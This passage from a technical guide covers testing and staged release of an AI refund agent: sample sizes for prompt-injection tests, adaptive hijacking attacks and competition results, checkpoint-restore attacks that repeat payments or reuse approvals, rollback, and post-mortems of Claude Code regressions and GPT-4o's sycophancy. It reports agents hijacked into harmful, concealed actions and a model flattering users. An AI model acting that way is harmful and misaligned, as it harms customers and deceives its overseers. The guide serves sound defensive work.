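For 60 clean runs, this gives 1 − 0.05^(1/60) = 4.9%. Dividing 3 by the number of runs gives almost the same answer.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

After 60 clean runs, as many as one in 20 injected tickets might still work. Ruling out a failure rate above one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs, so the rarest failures will probably appear only in tests on live traffic.

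The formula assumes independent runs on a representative sample of cases. Running one ticket 60 times measures the agent's response to that ticket, while running 60 different tickets once each measures an average across tickets. If the provider caches answers to identical inputs, 60 runs of the same ticket can provide little more information than one.

### Detecting a rise from 2% to 6%

Suppose the current agent requests an improper refund in 2% of injection cases, and the retailer wants to know if a new prompt has raised this to 6%. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real rise to 6%, known as 80% power. The standard formula for comparing two rates gives the number of runs for each version:

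*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.06 × 0.94) ÷ (0.06 − 0.02)² ≈ 373

The 1.96 comes from the 5% false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% power. At five seconds a run, 373 runs take about half an hour for each version. A test only for a rise needs 294 runs per version. With 60 runs per version, the original test would detect the rise about one time in five at best.

Testing many scenarios separately creates more false alarms. If each of 50 scenarios has a 5% chance of one, the chance of at least one false alarm is 92%. A correction such as Holm-Bonferroni sets stricter thresholds (here, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.1%), but stricter thresholds require more runs. Pooling similar injection cases into a few groups usually takes fewer runs.

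### Stopping early

A team can save runs by checking the result after each one and stopping once it looks clear, but this produces extra false alarms if the statistical test is designed for a single check. The sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, avoids this by fixing the thresholds for stopping in advance.

For the refund agent, the test would compare a failure rate of 2% with one of 6%. It starts with a ratio of 1. Each failure multiplies the ratio by 3 (0.06 ÷ 0.02), and each clean run multiplies it by 0.959 (0.94 ÷ 0.98). The test blocks the version if the ratio reaches 16 (0.80 ÷ 0.05) and accepts it if the ratio falls to 0.21 (0.20 ÷ 0.95). Three failures in the first 15 runs are enough to block the version, and 38 clean runs at the start are enough to accept it.

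On average, this test takes roughly 70 to 90 runs if the true rate is 2% or 6%. A fixed-size test against the same 2% standard would need around 120 to 130. The figure of 373 runs above isn't comparable because it also allows for uncertainty about the old version's rate. But stopping early leaves less evidence. After 38 clean runs, the upper bound on the failure rate is still 7.6%. The retailer should therefore use sequential tests to decide on routine changes and longer runs to measure how safe the agent is.

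### AgentAssay's statistical gate

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) builds these methods into a CI tool with three verdicts: pass, fail and inconclusive. If a team requires an 85% pass rate and 45 of 50 runs pass, the 95% interval for the true rate extends from about 79% to 96%, so the verdict is inconclusive. The same 90% over 200 runs is just enough to pass. The tool sends inconclusive results to a person, which is reasonable for tests of answer quality. For a security test, the retailer should hold the change until further runs give a clear verdict.

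Under the rule for comparing versions, the gate reports a regression only if the difference is statistically significant and the observed drop is at least as large as the smallest drop the team wants to detect. When the true drop is exactly that size, the observed drop will fall short about half the time. The gate will therefore miss about half of such regressions, however many runs the team does, although by Bhardwaj's theorem it should detect them with the chosen power. Setting the minimum well below the drop that matters avoids this problem.

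Bhardwaj's experiments used 7,605 runs on five models and cost $227. Bhardwaj introduced no faults, and the agents passed 100% of their tests throughout, so there was no drop in the pass rate to detect. In the main comparison, pass/fail tests detected 0% of behavioural changes, while comparing "fingerprints" of behaviour, such as which tools the agent used and how long its answers were, detected 86%. The 86% may include ordinary variation, and it doesn't show that fingerprints can identify harmful changes. Bhardwaj says experiments with deliberate faults are in preparation.

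The reported 78% reduction in runs from sequential testing has the same weakness. Every run passed, so every sequential test stopped after 22 runs instead of 100. For an agent that sometimes fails, the number of runs would vary and usually be larger.

### Two studies of release gates

Maiorano's gate for the marketing assistant ran on every merge for four weeks. It checked five measures, including whether the assistant passed at least 95% of safety tests. Most of the 38 runs used 59 to 133 tests. The gate rejected only the builds in the first two runs, both because too few answers cited a source.

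The study contains no evidence that the safety measure stopped anything, since removing it would not have changed any decision. The safety score was also identical in all runs with the same number of tests. All nine runs with 59 tests scored 97%, for example, which suggests that the same few cases failed each time and the gate let them through. A percentage threshold may suit answer quality, but it can leave a known security hole open indefinitely. Each known hole needs a fix or a named person who accepts the risk.

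In a separate check of 60 cases, a language-model judge agreed with the gate only slightly more often than chance (kappa 0.13). Maiorano attributes this to slow responses and routing errors, which a judge cannot detect from the text of a reply. A judge would also miss a refund that the reply doesn't mention.

The second study, *LLM Readiness Harness* (Maiorano, 2026), tested a gate on two deliberately faulty prompts. One biased the routing of support tickets, and the other omitted important safety rules. Each prompt ran on a set of 60 customer-support tickets and a set of 60 IT tickets, and the gate blocked all four runs. Without the safety rules, compliance with policy fell from over 90% to zero.

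The biased prompt was a harder test because, on the customer-support tickets, its routing accuracy rose by seven percentage points while policy compliance fell by eight. A gate that averaged the two might have approved it. Maiorano's gate treats policy as a separate requirement, so a good score elsewhere cannot make up for a violation. The retailer should also make passing its security tests a separate requirement.

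On the IT tickets, though, the gate blocked the biased prompt over drops of one to three points, or about one or two tickets. Scores can vary by more than that even when the prompt stays the same. Elsewhere in the study, one prompt's policy scores ranged from 85% to 90.5% across three runs of 200 IT tickets. The gate would probably block many harmless changes too, and four runs with faulty prompts cannot show how many. A gate can also miss regressions. Companies with far larger test suites have released regressions that passed their internal tests, as a later section describes.

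### A better prompt for one task can harm another

Even a general improvement to a prompt may need the full suite, because it can help on one task and harm another. Commey (2026), in *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, tested five prompt versions on two small open models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, using three tasks of 30 cases each. Adding general rules to the end of the user's prompt raised Qwen's score from 4 to 22 out of 30 for extracting structured data, but cut it from 26 to 9 for answering questions from supplied documents. Llama's score on the document task rose from 19 to 22.

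Qwen's drop is too large to be chance, but Llama's gain of three cases could easily be. Commey ran each case once and generated many cases from templates. The checks for the document task looked for citation marks and expected words, so they did not test whether the sources supported each answer. Larger models may also be less sensitive to such rules. Still, the experiment is a good reason to run every prompt change against all of the agent's tasks. A developer who edits the prompt to make the refund agent sound friendlier should run the injection and email tests as well as the refund tests.

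### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

A fixed set of injection cases overstates safety because real attackers adapt, as the attacks on 12 published defences showed. Developers also tend to defend against the specific attacks in the set, so the score can improve more than the agent's actual resistance.

In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compared existing attacks with new ones on an agent running Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the more resistant models at the time. The tests used AgentDojo, a public benchmark that simulates workplaces with tools. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that the strongest existing attack hijacked the agent in 11% of cases. The testers then developed new attacks on one group of tasks and tried them on another, where the best succeeded in 81% of cases.

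Repeated attempts also raised the attackers' average success rate across five harmful tasks, from 57% after one attempt to 80% after 25. If every attempt at every task had a 57% chance, at least one of 25 attempts would almost always succeed. The tasks must therefore have differed widely, with some attacks working easily and others hardly ever. An average doesn't show these differences, so the retailer should report results separately for refunds, emails and order lookups.

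Newer models resist those older attacks. According to *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), leading models have saturated the fixed benchmarks since autumn 2025. A clean result on one of these benchmarks is now normal for a leading model, so it is weak evidence that a particular agent is secure.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models. They succeeded 8,648 times, and every model failed at least once. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and also met conditions for concealing it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% to 8.5%, depending on the model. Participants could see the agent's whole conversation, which most people attacking the retailer could not. But even a 0.5% rate means an average of one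 success in 200 attempts, and attackers can send support tickets for free.

The competition also suggests that attacks that worked on the most resistant models make good test cases. They worked on other models 44–81% of the time, while attacks on weak models rarely worked on stronger ones. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from CAISI, adds that resistance did not consistently rise with a model's general ability, so an upgrade to a more capable model needs the injection tests too.

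*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found a similar gap for added defences, where those with low attack success on a fixed benchmark let through up to 50% of adaptive attacks. The comparison exaggerates the difference, because the fixed attacks ran on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 that the researchers had chosen as vulnerable. The model was also small, with about four billion parameters.

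Adaptive tests can overstate safety too. *RAISED* (2026), which presents a training method for resisting injections, tested it with an automated attack program that learns from its successes. The program got no useful signal to learn from, so the paper does not count its failure as evidence that the method resists adaptive attacks. *AutoDojo* (2026) cites an earlier case from image recognition, in which a later study broke 13 defences whose designers had already tested them adaptively. The retailer can check an attack program by first running it on a deliberately weakened copy of the agent. If the program fails there too, its failure against the real agent is not evidence that the agent is safe.

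The retailer should still run the fixed set in CI to check whether old attacks have started working again. Before each major release, it should also give skilled testers or an attack program, say, 1,000 attempts in the sealed environment, and let them change tactics after each failure. It should then add every successful attack to the fixed set. If all 1,000 attempts fail, the upper-bound formula doesn't apply, because the attempts are not a random sample of what future attackers will try. The report should instead state who attacked the agent, for how long and with what access.

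## Staged release: versioning, canaries and rollback in production

A version that passes every test can still have faults that appear only on live traffic. A staged release limits how many customers encounter them. To roll back, the team needs an exact record of what was running before.

### The release manifest

A manifest for the refund agent could look like this, with the digests shortened.

```yaml
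release: refund-agent-57
model: support-model-2026-10-14   # a dated version, never "latest"
system_prompt: sha256:9c41...
tool_definitions: sha256:e07b...
handlers: sha256:51fa...
lockfile: sha256:c2d8...
email_server: mail.example.com
settings: {max_tool_calls: 20, staff_approval_above_cents: 20000}
permissions: [orders.read, refunds.create, email.send]
permission_changes: none
memory_format: 3
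roll_back_to: refund-agent-56
```

Ge and colleagues count approval policies as part of a release, so the manifest includes the $200 limit above which staff decide. It also has one line for permission changes and another for the version to go back to, following an example in *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026). A reviewer is less likely to miss a new permission on its own line than among 40 edited lines of prompt.

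*AgentHub* (2025) describes a prototype registry for agents that stores each manifest under its own hash and ties test results to that hash. If the retailer does the same, nobody can approve release 57 using tests that ran on release 56. The client should also compare the manifest's digests with the files it loads and refuse to start if they differ, because the manifest alone can't stop it from loading the wrong files.

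### Why the parts must change together

Suppose that in release 56 the refund tool took an amount in dollars, and the system prompt specified dollars too. Release 57 switches both to cents. Customers dislike the new prompt's tone, so someone restores the old prompt but not the old tool. To refund a $45 lamp, the model may now enter 45. That passes every check because it is a positive whole number below the order's price in cents, so the handler pays the customer 45 cents and nobody sees an error. Restoring all of release 56 would have avoided this.

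Prompts also depend on the model. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco et al., 2026) describes moving an agent at the digital bank Nubank from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5. GPT-4.1 had looked up customer data before replying without an instruction to do so, but GPT-5 did it only after the team added one. Rolling back the prompt while keeping GPT-5 would presumably make the agent skip the lookup again.

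In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, Chattopadhyay, Halder and Roy (2026) measured how agents are affected when the interface changes but the tools still do the same work. With a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, the changes caused 22 failures on one benchmark and 45 on another. Adding irrelevant tools to the list caused most of the failures, and editing descriptions and schemas caused fewer. Checking each call and letting the model repair it fixed 19 of the 22 failures on the first benchmark and 33 of the 45 on the second. That method would not help the customer who received 45 cents, because the call was valid.

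Some teams version each part separately. Gupta and colleagues do this with instructions, procedures and tool descriptions, and *AURA* (2026) describes prompts in a database that engineers can revert without redeploying anything. Reverting one part is faster, and it is safe as long as every revert produces a new manifest and the team has tested that combination of parts. Commey's experiment, in which general rules helped one task and badly harmed another, is a good reason to retest the whole prompt after changing one step of a procedure, although Gupta and colleagues write that this isn't required.

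### When the old release no longer works

Providers retire models, so the release on the `roll_back_to` line may no longer start. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes a company that sells over a dozen products that use language models. It has to switch models roughly every 12 months. *When the Model Retires* (2026) examined such migrations in open-source projects. In 14 of 180 (8%), the application had failed silently. For example, one dog-breed identifier answered "Golden Retriever" every time. The true share is probably higher, since developers write about only the failures they notice. Some replacement models also rejected the old settings, so changing the model's name was not always enough.

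The retailer should therefore run release 56 on a few test tickets every week while it is the rollback target, and prepare a substitute before the shutdown date of release 56's model. *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (2026) recommends testing a new model on the old memory store. For rollback, the team must also test the old release on memory written by the new release.

### From shadow run to full release

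The numbers in this plan are judgements that the retailer would adjust with experience.

| Stage | Who is exposed | What the team measures | What promotes it | What stops it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow run | No customers; the new version reads 5,000 real tickets | Differences from the old version in tool calls, amounts and recipients | Reviewers can explain every difference in a refund | Any real payment or email |
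| Internal users | 100 employees with test orders | Wrong replies, tool errors, failed handovers to staff | One week without a serious fault | A payment outside the policy |
| Approval required | 500 customers a day | How often staff reject or change a refund | No more rejections than for the old version | A request for another customer's data |
| Canary | 1% of sessions | Refund totals, blocked calls, handovers, complaints | 6,000 sessions within limits set in advance | A confirmed wrong payment, or the daily refund ceiling |
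| Wider release | 5%, then 25%, then everyone | The same, for each type of ticket | At least one day within limits at each step | The same events as for the canary |

In the shadow run, order lookups can be real because they change nothing. The refund handler makes all its checks and returns the result a real refund would have given, but neither pays nor updates the order. The shadow version should also hold a token that doesn't authorize payments, in case the handler tries to pay anyway. Customers reply to the old version's messages, so the comparison becomes less fair as a conversation goes on.

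Some differences are normal variation. Gretz, Halfon and colleagues (2026), in *Validation-Driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads*, repeated recorded agent sessions live. At the 95th percentile, the repeats used up to 4.98 times as many input tokens as the originals. The retailer can measure this variation by running the old version in shadow as well and counting how often its runs differ on the same input. Averages can also hide faults. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) compared successive versions of commercial models on several benchmarks, and in all nine comparisons the newer version did reliably better on some items and reliably worse on others.

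The team should set the criteria for promotion before it sees the results. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) did this for a program that watches an agent for plausible-sounding false reports. The live trial was too quiet to score, and the paper reports that result instead of counting it as a pass. The retailer could, for example, require at least 200 damaged-goods tickets in its shadow run so that a quiet week does not count as evidence. New controls need a shadow run too, since a filter might block honest refunds. The company in *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) first runs new usage limits on real traffic without blocking anything.

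Employees help find confusing replies, but they know how the agent is supposed to work and seldom try to cheat it. The retailer should therefore also ask its security team to attack the agent at this stage.

During the approval stage, staff confirm every refund. At 30 seconds each, 500 sessions a day take about four hours of staff time. The experiment with Claude Code's permission prompts showed that people approve dangerous requests surprisingly often, so the team should include a few requests that it knows are wrong and count how many the staff catch.

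Some actions may never move past this stage. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists reversibility among the factors that determine an agent's risk. In one of its case studies, the automation company Dayos sorted its internal IT tickets by severity, reversibility and how practical human review would be. Its agent resolves about 60% of tickets without an engineer, needs an engineer's approval for 30%, and is not allowed to handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes. A reviewer audits a sample of the automated actions every two weeks.

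Dayos classes password resets and access requests as fully reversible. That is doubtful, because revoking an impostor's access does not undo the disclosure of what they have already read. The retailer should ask whether it can reverse the setting and what someone could do before it noticed the mistake.

### What a canary can detect

At 1% of traffic, the canary handles 1,000 of the retailer's 100,000 daily sessions. If a fault affects one session in 2,000, the chance that it occurs at least once in *n* sessions is

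1 − (1 − 1/2,000)ⁿ

| Share of traffic | Duration | Sessions | Chance that the fault occurs | Expected faulty sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 day | 1,000 | 39% | 0.5 |
| 1% | 3 days | 3,000 | 78% | 1.5 |
| 1% | 6 days | 6,000 | 95% | 3 |
| 5% | 1 day | 5,000 | 92% | 2.5 |
| 100% | 1 day | 100,000 | Almost 100% | 50 |

The chance of seeing the fault depends only on the number of canary sessions, so a larger share of traffic gives the same evidence sooner. A smaller share gives the team more time to react between faults. Commey advises exposing 5–10% of traffic for 24 to 48 hours, which would suit this retailer. But a shop with 2,000 sessions a day would get only 100 canary sessions in one day at 5%, and a 5% chance of seeing the fault. Teams should decide how many sessions they need and work out the percentage from that.

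A fault can also go unnoticed. If monitoring detects only half of the faulty sessions, the chance of detecting the fault within three days drops from 78% to 53%. Customers who receive too much money rarely complain, so the retailer should check every canary payment against the order and the refund policy each night.

Besides limiting traffic, a canary can restrict what the agent does. Lonkar (2026), in *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents*, suggests limits on users, tools, data types, number of calls, running time and budget. For the refund agent, the canary could send refunds above $50 to staff and leave memory unchanged. If every session still paid out $50, the loss would be $50,000 a day, so the canary also needs its own ceiling of, say, $2,000.

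These limits hide some faults. A mistake that affects only refunds between $50 and $200 cannot appear until the team raises the limit, so the team should treat raising it as a separate step with its own waiting period. The retailer should also assign users to the canary by customer rather than by session. Otherwise an attacker could keep opening tickets from the same account until one reached the new version.

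Lonkar adds that the new version must not modify itself during the canary, because the team would then be watching a different version from the one it tested. The team must also name someone with the authority to stop the canary, and that person needs fixed limits or a sequential test to decide when to stop it.

The detection formula assumes that ordinary customers trigger the fault at a steady rate, but an attack happens only when somebody launches it. If nobody has yet thought of a ticket that fools release 57, the team can't learn from a million clean sessions how it would respond to one. Attackers may also have little reason to study a version that only 1% of customers can reach. The team can send its own injected tickets to the canary from test accounts, but these tests cover only attacks the team knows about. The monitoring and the limits in the refund handler therefore have to stay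 in place after full release.

### Rolling back a release

A rollback of the refund agent has five steps.

1. Stop new sessions from reaching release 57, and pass its open sessions to staff.
2. Load the whole manifest for release 56.
3. Confirm that every machine is running it. The gateway in *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* distinguishes the revision an administrator has saved from the one it is enforcing, because a saved change is not yet live.
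4. Use the logs to list every refund, email and memory entry that came from release 57.
5. Correct what the retailer can still correct.

Moving open sessions straight to release 56 would be risky, because they still contain release 57's messages. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a less visible risk from the cache where a model server keeps intermediate results to save computation. In one test on open-weight models, cached results from an abandoned branch of a session changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 audited cases, although the request no longer contained the abandoned text. A company that runs its own models should clear this cache. The retailer rents its model and cannot clear the cache, so it has to rely on its provider to keep requests separate.

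Restoring the software leaves everything the agent did in the outside world as it was.

| Effect | What the retailer can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Refund paid | Ask for the money back, or write it off | Customers who did nothing wrong receive a demand for payment |
| Email sent | Send a correction | The recipient has read the first message and may hold the company to it |
| Memory corrupted | Delete the entries that release 57 wrote, or restore a snapshot | Decisions that the agent has already based on them |
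| Secret leaked | Revoke it, issue a new one and search for signs of use | Anything an intruder has already copied |

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) recommends pairing every action that has an outside effect with a compensating action. This follows the saga, an old database technique that splits a long job into a series of small ones, each with its own way of being undone. Developers should write the compensating actions in code. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) warns that a model asked to recover from a failure may choose the wrong undo step or give it the wrong inputs. Such an error, for example a second wrong payment, would add to the damage.

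Before compensating, the team must find out what happened. A payment service may complete a refund and then lose the connection, so the agent sees an error. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) explains that an error message does not prove nothing happened. The retailer should look up the refund in the payment system before retrying or reversing anything.

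The logs also need to link every outside action to the records that justified it, as *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory between sessions, recommends. If someone later finds a false memory entry, the retailer can then list the refunds that relied on it. Only 27 of the 435 works in the survey included any rollback mechanism.

### Restoring a session can repeat a payment

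Many agent frameworks can also return a single session to an earlier checkpoint, for example after a crash. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang et al., 2026) shows how this can cause a duplicate payment. An agent transfers $500 to Bob under a random reference number. A service that Bob controls then sends a malformed reply, which crashes the agent. The framework restores the session to a point before the transfer, and the agent tries again. The model generates a different reference number this time, so the bank treats the request as a new transfer and Bob receives $1,000 in total.

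In the researchers' tests of Qwen3-32B with a simulated bank, all ten restored sessions paid twice, while none of the ten sessions without a restore did. The researchers also found reports of repeated tool calls or similar problems in all 12 frameworks they surveyed. The tests were small and the reports vary in seriousness, but the mechanism is simple enough to matter for any agent that handles money.

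The refund handler described earlier stops only some of these repeats. A second full refund would bring the total above the order's price, so the handler rejects it. But if the agent refunds $40 of a $100 order and then repeats the request, the total is $80 and both payments go through. To prevent this, the client can create a key from the ticket number and the order item, and the handler can return the first result whenever it receives the same key again. The model must not create the key, because it may write a different one the second time.

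Restoring a checkpoint can also make a used approval work again. In Zheng and colleagues' second attack, an employee gets a manager's one-time approval to delete one customer's data, restores the agent to an earlier checkpoint, and uses the same approval to delete another customer's data. Both attempts succeeded when the server checked only the approval's signature, but every attempt failed when the server kept a list of used approvals. The researchers also propose a tool that compares new calls with recorded ones, but they have not built and tested it.

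### Revocation, shutdown and rehearsal

If release 57 may have leaked a token, the retailer should revoke the token before investigating further, even if that interrupts refunds. It must also check that revocation takes effect immediately. A service that checks only a token's signature will keep accepting a revoked token until it expires, just as the server in Zheng and colleagues' test accepted a used approval.

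Rollback does not help if release 56 has the same flaw, so the retailer also needs a way to shut the agent down. The switch must be outside the model. The client can stop passing calls to the handlers, and the payments manager can disable the token at the payment provider. Separate switches for refunds, email and the whole agent let the team stop refunds while customers can still ask where their order is. Staff cannot handle 100,000 sessions a day, so the shutdown plan needs a queue for refund requests and a notice telling customers how long they will wait.

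Lonkar recommends treating rollback as a tested procedure, with a package that contains the earlier configuration, tool and API versions, routing settings and any steps for converting memory. The retailer could rehearse it every three months by planting a harmless fault in a canary and measuring the time until the bad release's last action. If a fault affects every session, a 30-minute delay in rolling back means about 2,100 bad sessions at full traffic, compared with 21 in a 1% canary.

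### What companies and researchers have measured

Gupta and colleagues give the most detailed account of staged release in production, at Nubank. The company has more than 100 million users, but the agents serve only those who contact support about certain topics. The team releases new versions to 1–5% of traffic and monitors customer satisfaction, errors, handovers and the share of problems solved without staff. It launched each variant of its card-delivery agent at 1% of traffic and then increased the percentage. Satisfaction with the AI rose by 37 percentage points, and the share of problems solved without staff rose by 29 points.

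Those gains come from comparisons with an older agent that could only search help articles and pass customers to staff. They are good evidence that the new agents work better and that a large bank can release agents in stages. They do not measure how much harm the staged release prevented, and Gupta and colleagues do not report rollback times or how many versions failed at 1%. Customer satisfaction is also a poor way to detect security failures, since a customer who gets an undeserved refund will probably be satisfied.

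Another production account, *Tool-Making and Self-Evolving LLM Agents in Low-Latency Systems* (2026), describes an agent whose operators can revert a tool by changing a configuration setting. They have not needed to do so since deployment, so the procedure is untested in live use. The next section covers changes that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had to withdraw.

In *Governed Capability Evolution*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) measured rollback on a simulated robot arm. They gave the arm a series of upgrades, some with deliberate faults, and compared three policies over 15 runs.

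| Policy | Tasks completed | Unsafe upgrades activated in the final round |
|---|---|---|
| No upgrades | 65.5% | 0% |
| Install every upgrade at once | 72.9% | 60% |
| Checks, sandbox, shadow run, monitoring and rollback | 67.4% | 0% |

The staged process prevented the unsafe upgrades, but it kept only about two of the seven percentage points in task completion that immediate upgrades gained. These differences are small enough to be partly chance. The staged process had no unsafe activations in 15 runs, but the true rate could still be as high as 18%. Shadow runs detected 40% of the faults found before activation, including a kind of repeated retrying that the sandbox missed completely.

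When the researchers disturbed a simulated robot after an upgrade, rollback restored a safe, working state in 79.6% of attempts. Nobody had to notice the problem or find the right person to call, and the study's only timing, about two milliseconds of computing per rollback attempt, leaves out those delays. A robot's failures also differ from a support agent's, so the retailer should not expect the same percentages. Still, rollback failed about one time in five even in simulation, which is a good reason to rehearse it.

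Lonkar's proposal for agents that rewrite their own prompts or tools has had less testing. It requires fresh tests of each update before a canary. Lonkar simulated only the statistical part, with no real agent. When an automated judge overrated updates by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, a simple gate accepted at least one harmful update in 2,997 of 3,000 simulated series. A gate that corrected for the judge's bias accepted none. But when Lonkar measured the bias on unrepresentative cases, this gate accepted a harmful update in every series.

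The correction also requires a lot of testing. In Lonkar's example, the first update needs about 85,000 test comparisons for each of three measures, and four-fifths of these also need a score from a more reliable reference, such as human reviewers. The retailer could not do this much testing for every prompt edit. Lonkar's advice on canaries and recovery takes much less work to follow, but the simulation did not test it.

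## Post-mortems: prompt and model changes that were withdrawn

A post-mortem is an organisation's written account of a failure and its causes. Anthropic and OpenAI have published long post-mortems about changes they withdrew, and xAI has explained two edits to its chatbot's prompt in short posts. The Anthropic and OpenAI cases were failures of quality or behaviour, not attacks. They matter to a security team because a change that makes an agent easier to hijack would go through the same reviews, tests and release steps.

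### Three changes to Claude Code

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traces the complaints to three separate changes. Willison (2026) points out that the faults were in the harness, the software around the model, and not in the models themselves, so customers who used the same models through Anthropic's API did not notice anything.

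On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. At high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that Claude Code appeared frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was much faster on most tasks and only slightly less capable. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic first made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and on 7 April it reversed the change. Anthropic knew about the small loss in capability from its tests but misjudged how much users would mind it.

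On 26 March Anthropic released a change to how Claude Code handles the model's earlier reasoning. The program normally keeps this reasoning in the conversation so the model can see why it made each edit. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, the program was supposed to clear the old reasoning once, to make resuming cheaper. Because of a bug, it also cleared the reasoning on every later turn. The agent kept working without its earlier reasoning, repeated itself and chose odd tools. The bug also stopped the program from reusing cached input, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits early.

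The faulty code had passed several human and automated reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification and daily use by Anthropic's own staff. It failed only in sessions that had been idle for an hour. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug hard to reproduce. One ran only inside Anthropic, and the other changed how the program displayed reasoning, which hid the bug in most command-line sessions. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week, and the fix came out on 10 April.

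For the refund agent, the equivalent test is to have a customer reply the next day, because an agent that has lost its record of a $40 refund may request the refund again. The retailer should also list any running experiments in the release manifest, so staff can see when they are testing something different from what customers use.

The last change added an instruction to the system prompt because Anthropic's new model, Opus 4.7, tended to be wordy. The instruction limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic found no regression in several weeks of internal testing and released the instruction with the model on 16 April. While investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each (ablation), using a broader set of tests than before. One of these tests showed a 3% drop for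 both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

A drop that small is difficult to detect. Detecting a fall in pass rate from 80% to 77% takes about 2,900 runs of each version, according to the formula given earlier. Running the same tasks on both versions reduces that number, but a suite of 100 tasks would still usually miss the drop. Anthropic does not give the number of tasks, and it reports one test out of several, so part of the 3% may be due to chance. However, the drop appeared on two models, and removing a length limit does little harm even if the drop was due to chance.

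The faults also made each other harder to detect. The lower effort setting and the caching bug were both live from 26 March to 7 April and affected different groups of users. Anthropic began investigating complaints in early March, but at first it could not distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback, and neither its tests nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems.

Anthropic then announced new controls, most of which match a particular fault.

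| New control | Fault it addresses |
|---|---|
| More staff use the exact public version of Claude Code | Caching bug, in part, since tests of public builds had missed it too |
| The automated code reviewer can read related repositories | Caching bug |
| Every change to the system prompt gets a broad set of tests on each model, and ablations continue | Length limits |
| New tools make prompt changes easier to review and audit | Length limits |
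| Instructions meant for one model apply only to that model | Length limits, which also affected two older models |
| Changes that might make the agent less capable get a waiting period, broader tests and a gradual rollout | All three |

Some evidence supports the improved code reviewer. When Anthropic ran it on the faulty caching change with the related repositories available, it found the bug with Opus 4.7 but not with Opus 4.6. However, the test covered only one bug, which Anthropic already knew about, and did not measure false alarms.

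Automated review has since become more important to the team. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that by October Claude was writing about 90% of Claude Code, and one proposed change had gone through more than 50 rounds of review overnight. More rounds do not necessarily make a change safer, because a reviewer that lacks the context to see a bug may miss it every time.

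### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

A year earlier, OpenAI had released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company's review process didn't catch the problem.

The update combined several training changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One of them rewarded the model for the kind of responses that users gave a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Testing each change separately could not have revealed this combined effect.

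OpenAI's offline tests of the combined model generally looked good. So did a small A/B test, which gave some users the new version and compared their responses with everyone else's. Some of the expert testers who tried the model by hand said it felt slightly off. They were worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy. It decided to launch based on the A/B test and later called this "the wrong call".

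The A/B test's measures included thumbs-up ratings, which the new training rewarded the model for earning. A model that had learned to please users would therefore do well on those ratings, and testing it with more users would not have fixed this weakness.

A tester's vague doubt is a good reason to spend a few days looking for the cause, or to limit the new version to a small share of traffic for longer. It is less clear that OpenAI should always have let such doubts block a launch. OpenAI does not report how often testers have felt uneasy about updates that turned out fine, and a team that stopped for every vague doubt might release very little.

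The rollout began on Thursday 24 April 2025 and reached all users on Friday. OpenAI monitored early usage for the next two days, mostly after the update had reached everyone. The problem was clear by Sunday, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the worst of the behaviour. On Monday it began restoring the previous model. The full rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults.

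Patching a prompt is much faster than replacing a model, but it produces a combination of prompt and model that has had little testing. That risk was reasonable for a chatbot that flattered people, but adding a sentence to the prompt would be a weak repair for a security fault in the refund agent. A better first step would be for the retailer to switch off the refund tool while it restores the earlier release.

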